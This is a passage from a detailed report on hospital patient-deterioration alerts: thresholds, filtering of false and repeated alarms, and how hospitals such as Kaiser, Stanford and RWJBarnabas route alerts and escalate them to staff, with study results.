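A hospital could also set a quota, such as an alert for the six highest scores each day. This keeps the workload steady, but when many patients are sick at once, one with a 30% risk might rank seventh and get no alert. On a quiet day, a patient with a 2% risk might get one.

A fixed threshold treats both patients consistently, but staff may not have time to assess every alert. At the higher threshold, the example ward averages 4.3 alerts a day. If they arrive independently, about one day in seven will still bring more than the six that staff can assess. The unassessed alerts lower the average number of patients found from 0.30 a day to about 0.28. Real wards probably have more of these busy days, because events like a flu outbreak affect many patients at once.

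Under the basic rule, a hospital can raise the threshold somewhat on a busy day, when each false alert does more harm. An alert for a patient with a 30% risk is still worthwhile unless a false alert does at least 43% as much harm as a true one does good (0.30 ÷ 0.70). The hospital can therefore cap the threshold, so that every patient above a set level of risk gets an alert however busy staff are.

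It also needs extra staff for the days when those patients outnumber the available assessments. Singh and colleagues studied a similar reserve for intensive care, in which a hospital could convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovered some of the benefit lost to the bed shortage, although each false positive cost more. On a ward, the reserve could be a rapid response nurse who takes the alerts the ward's nurses can't get to.

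## Removing false and repeated alerts, and the delay this costs

Even with a well-chosen threshold, most alerts are false, and many of the others repeat something that staff already know. Hospitals can filter out some of these alerts before they reach staff. But a filter may also remove a true alert or delay it by seconds or hours, and any delay shortens the response window.

### Switching off alarms that need no response

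The simplest ways to reduce false and repeated alerts add no delay. Staff stop monitoring measurements that a patient no longer needs, fit the alarm limits to the patient, and pause alarms before a procedure that would set them off. Hospitals often combine these practices in a bundle, a short set that nurses carry out together. The CEASE bundle, for example, covers communication about alarm settings, daily electrode changes, checking whether monitoring is appropriate, setting limits for each patient, and education.

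According to Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, the developers of CEASE reported 31% fewer alarms with it. To test whether a reminder would further improve nurses' alarm habits, Topçu's group placed a laminated card under each monitor in one intensive care unit in Istanbul, where 62 nurses used it for 15 days. In three other units, 53 nurses carried on as usual. Researchers observed each unit for 24 hours before and after.

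In the unit with the cards, the average response time fell from 43.0 to 35.2 seconds for low-priority alarms, from 35.5 to 30.1 for medium-priority alarms and from 13.0 to 10.0 for high-priority ones. Low- and medium-priority alarms also repeated 8% to 10% less often. The nurses' average score on a fatigue questionnaire rose from 68.7 to 74.9 out of 84, where a higher score means less fatigue.

This is weak evidence that the card caused the improvement. Only one unit received it, so any other change in that unit could explain the results. The nurses also knew that researchers were observing them. The control units' figures for repeated alarms were identical to two decimal places before and after, which is unlikely for two separate days of observation.

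*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after three mannequins in a simulated stepdown unit. Half of them worked with a monitor that gave 18 alarms. For the other half, the researchers removed seven alarms that needed no action, leaving 11. The first group answered 68.9% of the alarms and the second 86.7%.

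This gain could come entirely from removing alarms that people were right to skip, because both versions contained the same eight alarms that needed action. A person who answered all eight would score 69% in the first version by also answering about four of the others, and 87% in the second by also answering one or two. The share of answered alarms that participants handled wrongly fell from 9.5% to 2.6%, which is better evidence of a benefit.

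Poorly fitted limits can produce constant alarms from patients who are well. Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, recorded 16,212 hours of data from 49 premature babies in Kenya. The default limits for oxygen saturation were 85% and 96%, and half of all readings fell outside them, mostly above the upper limit. That limit guards against giving a baby too much oxygen, so it has little use for a baby breathing ordinary air. The study's protocol recommended switching it off for those babies, but staff did not do so consistently.

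Widening an alarm limit to fit the patient delays the alarm until the patient is sicker. A nurse may also widen a limit for a good reason and leave it wide after that reason has gone. Staff therefore need to review changed limits, for example at each handover.

### Waiting before an alarm sounds

Many alarms end by themselves within seconds, and a monitor that waits before sounding will stay silent for these. *Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) includes a study, first published in 2009, that estimated how much such a delay could help. An observer spent 200 hours in a medical intensive care unit in Utah and recorded 1,214 alarms, half of which lasted 17 seconds or less. Staff acted on 280 of the alarms. Each of the other 934 was either ignored or went unanswered because nobody qualified to deal with it came.

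A wait of 14 seconds would have removed about half of those 934 alarms, and a wait of 19 seconds about two-thirds. The observer also found that 152 of the 934 were ventilator alarms that staff had caused by clearing the patient's airway, cleaning the patient's mouth, or washing or turning the patient. Software that recognized these tasks, combined with the 19-second wait, would have left 274 alarms.

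These estimates count an alarm as unnecessary if nobody acted on it, although some of these alarms may have needed a response. A 19-second wait would also silence any of the 280 useful alarms that ended sooner. It would not reduce the number of infusion pump alarms, which continue until someone deals with them.

In the Kenyan data, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, even though the devices were already set to wait 15 seconds before alerting. This suggests that a longer wait would remove many more alarms, but Masabo and colleagues did not test one. Some short alarms may also have signalled a real problem that ended because a nurse helped the baby.

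Hospitals can estimate the effect of a longer wait from stored readings. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* did this with 94,575 hours of data from 3,430 patients on general wards. The table gives the expected number of low-oxygen alarms per patient per day:

| Wait before the alarm | Limit 81% | Limit 85% | Limit 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.9 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
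| 30 seconds | 0.7 | 3.7 | 22.8 |
| 40 seconds | 0.6 | 2.7 | 17.5 |

At an oxygen limit of 85%, doubling the wait from 20 to 40 seconds removes 44% of the alarms. Lowering the limit from 89% to 85% removes 83% of alarms at a 20-second wait. But the lower limit can delay the alarm by far more than 20 seconds if the patient's oxygen falls slowly, and a patient who stays at 87% never sets it off.

The better choice also depends on the measurement. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimated the effect of both changes on one ward:

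| Alarm | Change in limit | Fewer alarms with new limit | Fewer alarms with 10 more seconds' wait | Fewer alarms with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low blood pressure | 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heartbeat | 40 to 35 beats a minute | 8% | 55% | 97% |

The blood pressure readings came from an inflatable cuff, which measures only occasionally. A ten-second wait rarely brings a new reading, which is probably why waiting helped so little. The figures are upper bounds, because it was not possible to tell from the data which alarms would later have crossed the new limit too.

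*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Mayo Clinic unit in Minnesota tested wider limits and a longer delay for oxygen alarms on real patients. The researchers first watched how staff responded to low-priority alarms. Of 131 that ended by themselves, 128 needed no intervention. The unit then widened the limits from 90–95% to 88–97%, which reduced these alarms from 14 to 10 per patient per hour. Lengthening the delay for low readings from 10 to 20 seconds reduced them to 6. After further changes, including a lower limit of 86%, the rate settled at 5 to 6.

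The babies spent half of their time within the target range both before and after the changes, so their oxygen levels did not get worse on average. That average doesn't show whether staff reached the few babies with serious dips any later. The changes also did not noticeably restore trust in the alarms. In a survey before the project, 84% of staff agreed that frequent alarms lead people to ignore them or switch them off inappropriately, compared with 91% afterwards.

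### When waiting is safe

Delaying an alert makes sense if the problem often ends by itself and the patient can safely go without help in the meantime. For most patients, brief dips in oxygen meet both conditions. A 20-second delay gives the reading time to recover, and if it doesn't, the delay does little harm to a patient with several minutes of oxygen in reserve.

Ventricular fibrillation meets neither condition. It almost never stops without a shock, so waiting does not help staff judge whether they are needed. The 20-second wait also takes up a sixth of the two-minute target for delivering that shock. At the Dutch rate of 6% lower survival per minute, it would reduce a patient's chance of survival by about 2% in relative terms.

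Some patients with low oxygen can't wait for a delayed alert, because critically ill people can run out of oxygen within seconds. A hospital can protect them with a second, lower limit that sounds the alarm immediately. For example, the monitor might wait 20 seconds when oxygen readings are below 88% but sound at once below 80%.

An alarm may take longer to sound than the delay shown on the settings screen, because oximeters also smooth their readings by averaging them over several seconds. The devices in Kenya averaged over 8 seconds and then waited for 15, so the alarm could take around 20 seconds to sound after a sudden drop.

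Alerts from models that use the patient's record can be delayed too, but for much longer. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a model that estimates the risk of sepsis every hour. Each estimate above 50% counts as a warning, and staff receive an alert only after a set number of warnings within a set number of hours. If the rule requires three warnings, the alert comes at least two hours after the first one. That would use up most of the three hours that guidelines allow for a patient with possible sepsis and no shock, if those hours were counted from the first warning.

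A rule that requires three warnings works only if each warning is based on new information. If no new measurements are taken between ward rounds, one wrong entry could produce all three. A hospital could instead require a second measurement and ask a nurse to take it immediately after the first warning.

### Checking the signal behind an alarm

Software can also check whether an alarm is true by analyzing the signals that caused it. If a monitor reports that the heart has stopped but a finger sensor shows a steady pulse, the alarm is almost certainly false, and the software can silence it without waiting.

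First, the software has to check whether the pulse signal is reliable. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* describes several ways to do this. One is to run two heartbeat detectors, one more sensitive to noise than the other, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of a bad signal. Even a clean signal can lead to a false alarm if the monitor misidentifies the heart rhythm, so the software also has to recognize the rhythm. *SL-S4Wave* (2026) shows a case in which the monitor misidentified atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that starts in the heart's upper chambers, as ventricular tachycardia.

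A public competition in 2015, which 38 teams entered, gave researchers a common test for these programs. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes how the organizers collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening rhythms from four hospitals in the US and Europe. At least two experts reviewed each alarm. The organizers published 750 and kept the other 500 hidden for testing.

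The competition had two tracks. In the real-time track, programs could use only data from before the alarm, so they added almost no delay. In the retrospective track, they could also use the 30 seconds after it. The score penalized programs heavily for suppressing true alarms:

score = 100 × (true alarms kept + false alarms removed) ÷ (true alarms kept + false alarms removed + false alarms kept + 5 × true alarms suppressed)

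A suppressed true alarm adds five to the denominator, while a false alarm that gets through adds one. Both also reduce the numerator by one, so the penalty for suppressing a true alarm is a little under five times the penalty for letting a false one through. At a score of about 80, one more suppressed true alarm lowers the score about as much as four more false alarms.

The winner of the real-time track scored 81.39. It removed 88% of false alarms and kept 92% of true ones, so it would have silenced about one in 12 alarms for life-threatening rhythms. The winner of the retrospective track scored 85.04, removing 80% of false alarms and keeping 99% of true ones. One of the organizers' sample programs, which mainly compared heart rates from the pulse signals with the alarm's limits, removed only 38% of false alarms and lost 14% of true ones.

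### True alarms lost per false alarm removed

A hospital can put the harm and the benefit of any filter into a single figure:

true alarms lost per false alarm removed = (share of true alarms lost × number of true alarms) ÷ (share of false alarms removed × number of false alarms)

The hidden test set had 157 true alarms and 343 false ones. The winning real-time entry removed 88% of the false alarms (about 302) but also 8% of the true ones (about 12.6), or one true alarm for every 24 false ones.

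| Program | True alarms kept | False alarms removed | False alarms removed per true alarm lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the real-time track | 92% | 88% | 24 |
| Winner of the retrospective track, without later data | 94% | 77% | 28 |
| Winner of the retrospective track, with 30 more seconds | 99% | 80% | 175 |

The last two rows are for the same team, so comparing them shows roughly how much the 30 seconds helped. The figure of 175 is uncertain because the organizers tested the retrospective track on only half of the hidden alarms, and 1% of the true alarms in that half is about one alarm.

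By these figures, the winning real-time filter does more good than harm only if losing a true alarm is less than 24 times as bad as hearing a false one. Many clinicians would consider losing a true cardiac arrest alarm much worse than that. Losing a true alarm isn't always harmful, though, since most of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms in the San Francisco study were for episodes too brief to need drugs.

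Clifford and colleagues suggested that results like these might justify reconsidering the limit on alarm delay, which the US standard for heart monitors set at ten seconds. A thirty-second delay may be acceptable for some fast rhythms, but it would take up a quarter of the two-minute target for ventricular fibrillation.

The result also depends heavily on how many alarms are false before filtering. Suppose a filter loses 8% of true alarms and removes 88% of false ones for every rhythm. In the test set, 90 of the 102 alarms for a stopped heart were false, so the filter would remove about 80 false alarms for each true one lost. But 68 of the 73 alarms for an extremely fast heartbeat were true, so it would lose about five true alarms while removing about four false ones. A hospital should therefore calculate how many false alarms the filter removes per true alarm lost for each type of alarm,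 and leave it off where most alarms are true.

### The best recent results

Recent work has concentrated on ventricular tachycardia, which was the hardest rhythm for the leading programs in 2015. In 2026, a model by Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues, trained to reconstruct blood pressure as well as classify alarms, scored 85.08 on the competition's formula, compared with the previous best real-time score of 80.08 on the same data. At that data set's mix of true and false alarms, the new model removes about 50 false alarms for each true one it loses. It classifies an alarm in at most four milliseconds, so it uses almost none of the response window.

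Their comparison table also includes a 2026 model that other researchers pretrained on data from 1.7 million people. Its C-statistic was slightly higher, at 0.967 compared with 0.961, but the table doesn't give the share of true alarms the model would silence.

The best result from 2025 comes from *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola, Michael and colleagues, 2025). According to the same table, 95% of the alarms its model kept were true, compared with 74% for the 2026 model. But the 2025 model used data from after the alarm, which a monitor could do only by delaying the sound. Even so, it lost 6% of true alarms, compared with 4.2% for the 2026 model.

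Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues also tested how sensor failure affects their model. Removing both the blood pressure and the finger pulse signals lowered the model's score by about 5 points, while replacing them with random noise lowered it by 10. A loose sensor that keeps sending noise may therefore harm the model's performance more than one that has fallen off, so software should discard a bad signal before the model uses it.

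### Holding back repeated alerts

A patient whose risk stays high can trigger the same alert repeatedly. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a model scores stepdown patients every 20 minutes and pages a nurse if the risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours is above a threshold. If every high score triggered a page, a patient who stayed above the threshold for six hours would trigger 18 pages. The system instead sends one page and then holds back all others about that patient for six hours, according to DIHI, Duke's institute for health innovation.

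The snooze originally lasted four hours, and the hospital lengthened it while working with the nurses who receive the pages. Even so, by mid-April 2026 the system had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, or nearly three per stay.

A long snooze can hide real events. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, replayed intensive care records hour by hour and looked for 175 cases of sepsis, kidney injury or other organ failure. A simple rule that alerted whenever a patient met the criteria caught 84.6% of them, with 45.3 alerts per case caught. With a 12-hour snooze, the rule produced only 5.9 alerts per case caught, but it caught 69.7% of the cases. The snooze removed about 6,000 alerts, and the rule missed 26 more cases, or one for every 230 alerts removed. Some of those 26 cases might have triggered an alert later, since the researchers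 counted only alerts within two hours of the start of the problem.

The danger is greatest when a patient develops a second, unrelated problem. Suppose a system with an alert threshold of 65 and a six-hour snooze is watching a patient with pneumonia:

| Time | Patient | Score | Alert with a plain snooze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Breathes fast because of pneumonia | 72 | Yes |
| 9:00 | Improves with oxygen | 60 | No |
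| 10:00 | Starts to bleed from a stomach ulcer | 58 | No |
| 10:40 | Heart rate rises | 68 | No, snoozed |
| 11:20 | Blood pressure falls | 84 | No, snoozed |
| 14:00 | Snooze ends | 88 | Yes |

The nurse treated the pneumonia at 8:00 and has no reason to suspect bleeding. The snooze delays the next alert by 3 hours and 20 minutes, from 10:40 to 14:00, when the patient may already be in shock.

One remedy is to break the snooze if the score rises well above its level at the last alert. With a margin of 10 points, the next alert would come at 11:20, when the score reaches 84. This still misses the first sign at 10:40, because the score of 68 is lower than the 72 that the pneumonia caused. A hospital therefore needs several rules:

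- **Further rise:** Alert again if the score is at least 10 points higher than at the last alert.
- **Recovery and return:** End the snooze if the score stays below the threshold for an hour, so that the next crossing counts as new. In the example, this produces an alert at 10:40.
- **New problem:** Snooze only alerts about the same problem. An alert about breathing should not silence one about blood pressure.
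- **Immediate danger:** Never snooze an alert for something that could kill within minutes.

The snooze should also start only when a clinician has assessed the patient. If it starts when the system sends the alert, and nobody sees that alert, the patient can go six hours without help or another warning.

Each of these rules will let some false repeats through, though the hour of recovery prevents a score that hovers around 65 from triggering a new alert every 20 minutes. Before choosing the margin and the times, a hospital can test each rule on its past records and count how many alerts it adds and how many more deteriorations it catches.

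### Merging alerts into episodes

ICUGuardian, a system from Yang's group, replaces the fixed snooze with a record of each problem. It uses large language models to review an intensive care patient every hour, and it stores earlier findings, treatments and alerts. When it proposes an alert, fixed rules check this record. If the same problem is still open, the rules block the alert unless new evidence has appeared since the last alert and the patient has become worse. A new problem, or one that returns after ending, triggers an alert as usual.

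ICUGuardian caught 71.4% of the same 175 cases, with 2.6 alerts per case caught. The simple rule with its 12-hour snooze caught about the same share but produced more than twice as many alerts. The same language model without the memory, the fixed rules or the division of work between several agents caught only 13.1%. In further tests, removing the fixed rules alone also made the results clearly worse.

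These 175 cases came from only 50 of the 100 intensive care stays in the full test. Yang and colleagues also favored stays with more events than usual, so a larger share of alerts would probably be false on an ordinary unit. After merging, 41 of the 319 alerts for these problems were still duplicates. In a separate test, the system failed to anticipate 13 of 61 treatments, and merging caused one of those misses.

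ICUGuardian also blocks an alert that a patient will need a treatment if the patient is already receiving it, because staff already know. But a patient on a drug to raise blood pressure can still get worse and need a higher dose, so the system has to monitor for that separately.

A system that merges repeated alerts depends on its earlier decisions being right. For the 2015 competition described in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015) kept alarms from the same patient at least five minutes apart and did not address repeats. They warn that a program that relies on its earlier decisions may carry a mistake from one alarm to the next. If a system wrongly attributes falling blood pressure to a known problem, it may withhold later alerts for the same reason.

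### Using several filters together

Hospitals usually combine these methods, so their losses add up. Suppose new limits keep 99% of true alerts, a short wait keeps 98%, a signal check keeps 96% and a snooze keeps 95%. If each filter loses true alerts independently of the others, together they keep 88% (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.95). This would reduce a system's sensitivity from 80% to about 71%.

The delays also add up. If an oximeter averages over 8 seconds, waits for 20 and then sends its signal to a program that needs 30 more seconds of data, the alert could take almost a minute to sound. That may be fine for a mild dip in oxygen but not when a patient has stopped breathing. A hospital should measure sensitivity and latency after the last filter, because those figures apply to the alerts staff receive. It should also record every alert the filters remove, so it can check later whether any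 of those patients came to harm.

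## Deciding who is told, and what happens if nobody answers

An alert that passes every filter still has to reach someone who will act on it. Hospitals have tried sending alerts by four main routes: to nurses in another building who check the patient's record, to technicians who screen the alerts for nurses, to the patient's own nurse and physician together, or directly to the rapid response team. The routes differ in how fast they bring a clinician to the bedside, how many people they interrupt and how clearly they put one person in charge.

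### Nurses off site check the record

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, uses a system called Advance Alert Monitor. Every hour, its model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. A risk of 8% or more triggers an alert. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) reports that this threshold has a sensitivity of 49% and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

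Ward staff don't receive these alerts. During a pilot at two hospitals they could see the scores on a dashboard. Kaiser removed the display when it extended the program to the other 19 hospitals and placed a remote nurse between the model and the rapid response team, as *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done* describes. The remote nurse reads the record and calls a rapid response nurse at the hospital if the patient seems to be in danger. Slides from Kaiser Permanente list a time limit for each person, counted from the alert:

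| Time limit | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Remote nurse | Reviews the record and calls the rapid response nurse |
| 3 hours | Rapid response nurse | Talks to the ward nurse, has the vital signs checked again and calls the physician |
| 6 hours | Physician | Examines the patient and tells the team the plan |

These limits are workable only because the model can predict deterioration up to 12 hours ahead. But a patient can get worse two hours after the alert, while the rapid response nurse is still within the limit, so the remote nurse has to recognize the urgent cases and call about them at once.

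This route spares ward staff most false alerts but needs many nurses. AHRQ's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, puts the rapid response staffing at 4.2 full-time nurses per hospital, enough to fill one post around the clock (168 hours a week ÷ 40) before any allowance for vacation or illness. The remote nurses are additional, but all 21 hospitals share them. They handle more than 16,000 alerts a year, according to Kaiser Permanente. That is about 44 a day across all the hospitals, so a remote reviewer hired by a single hospital would have only about two a day to review.

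Hiding the scores also has a drawback. A rapid response nurse quoted in Kaiser's slides estimated that about 20% of alerts are real, and wanted to see the scores directly to improve the team's own screening.

Kaiser switched the system on hospital by hospital between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to a response with 28,462 in which the patient crossed the threshold before the hospital had the system. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for illness, age and the general trend in deaths, the relative risk was 0.84 (margin of error 0.78 to 0.90), a 16% lower risk of death. Patients who never triggered an alert did no worse with the system in place than without it, so there was no sign that the program drew staff away from them.

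Only the first three hospitals started using the alerts in random order, and Kaiser chose the order of the rest for practical reasons. More seriously, Escobar found no clear difference in how often staff measured vital signs or which treatments they gave. If the alerts saved lives by speeding up care, the records should show some sign of faster care. Escobar could not rule out that a broader change in the hospitals' culture explains the result.

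### Technicians screen the alerts

At Houston Methodist, technicians in an operations room and a remote intensive care nurse review alerts from wearable patches before they reach the ward. The technicians dismiss about half of the alerts. Technicians are easier to find than experienced nurses, and Houston Methodist expanded its group of technicians partly by reassigning staff from heart rhythm monitoring.

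Ward nurses receive at most half of the alerts this way, but each review takes time. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the monitoring dashboard can also take up to 20 minutes to synchronize fully, so this route suits only problems that develop slowly.

The main danger is that a technician wrongly dismisses an alert, because then no nurse or physician hears about the patient. Nguyen and colleagues report how many alerts the technicians dismissed, but not how many patients got worse after a dismissal. Without that number, a hospital can't tell whether the technicians removed only false alerts. Responsibility is also divided, because operations room staff watch the readings but ward staff have to deal with a low battery or a patch that stops sending data.

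Narcisse, Ishaq and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring and Earlier CERT Activation*, compared outcomes at the system's main hospital for 656 patients from before each ward received the patches and 464 from afterward. All had needed both the emergency team and a transfer to intensive care. The average illness severity score at transfer fell from 90.0 to 84.0. Deaths in intensive care fell from 11.6% to 8.4%, but that difference could be due to chance.

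The lower severity might mean that staff caught problems earlier. It could also mean that they started sending patients to intensive care who were less sick, which would lower the average without helping anyone. The study leaves out patients whom staff treated successfully on the ward, who would have benefited most. The hospital also introduced hourly charting and special rounds for high-risk patients over the same period.

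Severity at transfer fell by about nine points for daytime calls to the emergency team but only three for calls at night, which could be chance. The patches work equally well day and night, so if the difference is real, it probably comes from what happens after the alert.

### The patient's nurse and physician together

Stanford Hospital's alerts skip the review and go directly to the nurse and physician who know the patient. The team that designed this route had noticed that physicians spend most of their day moving between units, while nurses stay on one. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes the checklist for the meeting that follows an alert. The nurse and physician agree on why the patient might be getting worse, check basics such as oxygen needs and intravenous access, and decide what to change.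 They also agree in advance on what to do if the patient continues to get worse.

The nurse and the physician both receive every alert. Neither is in charge until they meet, when they are supposed to decide who will be. Meeting takes more of their time than a phone notification, but it prevents the nurse from worrying about a patient whose physician is unaware of the problem.

Gallo and colleagues evaluated this route using regression discontinuity. A patient whose highest score was 64.9 is almost the same as one who reached 65.0, but only the second patient's team received an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at 65 probably comes from the alert and the meeting. Of 9,938 patients admitted to four units, the main analysis used the 963 whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold.

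At the threshold, the alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The uncertainty range is 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true benefit could be tiny or very large. Data from before the launch showed no such drop at the threshold, which supports the method. But when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold, the range also included no effect. The estimated effect on deaths was close to zero and too imprecise to show either a benefit or a harm.

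The result applies only to patients near a score of 65. A patient who reaches 85 may look so ill that staff would have acted without an alert.

### Straight to the rapid response team

RWJBarnabas Health texts alerts from the same Epic index to its rapid response team, with the main reason for each alert. Its leaders considered sending the alerts to the bedside nurse or the attending physician, who has overall responsibility for the patient. They chose the rapid response team to reduce administrative work and avoid delays, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

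Sending alerts directly to the critical care team is the quickest way to bring its staff to a ward patient, and it makes clear who has to respond. Ward nurses are interrupted less, but the team receives every false alert and may be busy with a cardiac arrest when the next alert arrives.

Among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, deaths fell from 23.1% before the system to 18.6% after it, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for risk (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). The team visited patients during 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

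These figures work out to one fewer death for every 2.7 additional stays with a team visit (12.2 ÷ 4.5). Few treatments work that well, so the visits probably don't explain the whole drop. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the patient's record and messages to the team. A before-and-after comparison would also include the effect of any other improvement in care.

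Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) found a similar pattern in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, also a before-and-after study. After a British hospital began automatically sending abnormal vital signs to its rapid response team, notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263.

A randomized trial was less encouraging. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) compared sending alerts to the rapid response team with hiding them, in 571 patients. With the alerts, 17.8% of patients were transferred to intensive care, compared with 18.2% without them. The alerts did not reduce deaths either, though hospital stays were slightly shorter. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on deaths, but it has the strongest design of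 any study of sending alerts to a rapid response team.

### Why these results can't rank the routes

| Route | Speed | Interruptions | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote nurse (Kaiser) | Slow, up to 3 hours to a bedside assessment | Few, after a nurse's review | Clear, with one person and a time limit at each step |
| Technician, then remote nurse (Houston) | Two reviews before the ward hears | At most half of alerts reach the ward | Passes from the operations room to the ward |
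| Nurse and physician (Stanford) | No review | Two people for every alert | Shared until they meet |
| Rapid response team (RWJBarnabas) | No review | The team receives every alert | Clear at first, then shared with the ward |

Choosing the route with the biggest fall in deaths would be a mistake, because each hospital changed several things at once. Kaiser gave its rapid response nurses no other patients, Houston put sensors on patients whom nurses had previously checked every four hours, Stanford added a structured meeting, and RWJBarnabas trained its staff. The models, thresholds and patients also differed.

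Studies also measure success in conflicting ways. At Stanford, Gallo and colleagues counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome that the alert should prevent. At RWJBarnabas, the alert was meant to bring the team, so more calls meant that the escalation process was working. By Stanford's measure, RWJBarnabas's 12-point rise in team visits would count as a failure, although fewer patients died.

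In *Real-Time Machine Learning Alerts to Prevent Escalation of Care* (2024), Mount Sinai sent alerts to either the patient's own team or the rapid response team, depending on the predicted risk. The study compared 1,488 patients on units with alerts to 1,252 on units without them. After adjustment, patients on units with alerts moved to a higher level of care at a 43% greater rate, but deaths in the hospital or within 30 days were 24% lower. Patients were not assigned at random, and the result for deaths was barely statistically significant.

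To measure how much the choice of recipient matters, a hospital would have to change only who receives the alert and keep the model, threshold and staffing the same. Stanford planned a similar comparison. Under the protocol by Holdsworth and colleagues, physicians on all six units would receive alerts first, and nurses would then be added one unit at a time, which could have shown how much it helps to include nurses. The evaluation by Gallo and colleagues covers only alerts sent to both physicians and nurses.

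Until someone makes such a comparison, a hospital has to decide who gets the alert first based on its lead time and staff. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* found that the Epic index's high-risk threshold gave a median lead time of one hour, compared with eight hours for NEWS, a simple score that nurses can calculate by hand. Kaiser's first step alone could use up that one hour, so it makes more sense to send the alert directly to someone who can treat the patient. If a score gives eight hours of warning but many false alerts, a review takes up little of that time and spares the ward a lot of work.

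### How long a chain of recipients takes

Whichever route a hospital chooses, the first recipient will sometimes be unable to answer. The usual solution is a chain, in which the system waits a set time and then tries the next person. Suppose the wait is two minutes, and each person accepts 80% of the alerts they receive, always within that time. The first person leaves 20% of alerts unanswered at two minutes, the second leaves 4% at four minutes, and the third leaves 0.8% at six minutes.

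The system could also tell two people at once and try a third after two minutes:

| | One at a time | Two at once, then a third |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered after 2 minutes | 20% | 4% |
| Unanswered after 4 minutes | 4% | 0.8% |
| Unanswered after 6 minutes | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| People interrupted per alert, on average | 1.24 | 2.04 |

Alerting two people at once saves two minutes when the first person would have missed the alert, but it doubles the number of initial interruptions. On a ward with six alerts a day, staff would be interrupted about 12 times a day instead of seven.

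The gain from alerting two people disappears if each assumes the other will go. Only 4% of alerts go unanswered when both people accept 80%, but about 20% do when each accepts only 55% (0.45 × 0.45), the same as with one person who accepts 80%. Staff in the Swedish emergency departments described this problem when the whole team shared responsibility for the monitors. A hospital can reduce it by alerting two people but naming one as responsible, and by showing both when one has accepted.

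The calculation for the chain also assumes that recipients miss alerts for unrelated reasons, but a cardiac arrest can occupy everyone on the ward, and a network failure can silence every phone. If nobody can answer 5% of alerts for such a reason, 5.8% will be unanswered after six minutes, about seven times as many as in the simple calculation. The last person in the chain should therefore work outside the ward and, if possible, receive the alert through a different system.

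The wait at each step counts toward the time budget. In the earlier example of a patient who stops breathing, the alert had to reach someone within two minutes. A chain that waits two minutes before trying a second person would be too late for one patient in five. For such high-priority alarms, the system should alert everyone nearby immediately.

### A chain that runs for hours

For slower problems, the waits can be much longer. *Clinical implementation of a machine learning system to detect deteriorating patients* (Romero-Brufau, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2021) tested an escalation chain on four Mayo Clinic units with about 100 beds. The score combined a model's prediction with the nurse's rating of concern about the patient.

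| Step | Who receives the alert | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient's nurse and the nurse in charge of the unit | Check the patient and enter new vital signs and a new rating within 30 minutes |
| 2 | The resident physician, physician assistant or nurse practitioner with the unit's pager | Evaluate the patient within 2 hours |
| 3 | The holder of the same pager | Evaluate the patient again within 1 hour and consider other diagnoses |
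| 4 | The attending physician | Make a plan with the whole team |

After each step, the system recalculated the score and went to the next step only if the score was still above the threshold. This kind of chain escalates when the patient doesn't improve, as well as when nobody answers. If a nurse answers within a minute and treats the patient, but the treatment doesn't work, the system still alerts someone more senior.

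The median time from the start of deterioration to a response, which includes latency as well as response time, fell from 63.2 to 40.8 minutes, while it rose by about 5 minutes on similar units without the system. Deaths, transfers to intensive care and rapid response calls did not change significantly. The chain clearly made staff act sooner, but the study was too small to show whether that saved lives.

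The design had some weak points. If every step used its full time, the attending physician heard about the patient three and a half hours after the first alert. Steps 2 and 3 used the same pager, so a dead battery would block both. Everyone who received an earlier alert also received the later ones, which added up to 12 messages about a patient who went through all four steps. After the last step, the system disabled alerts about that patient for 21 hours, so staff would have to notice any new problem themselves. Staff could call the rapid response team at any time.

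### Fall alerts

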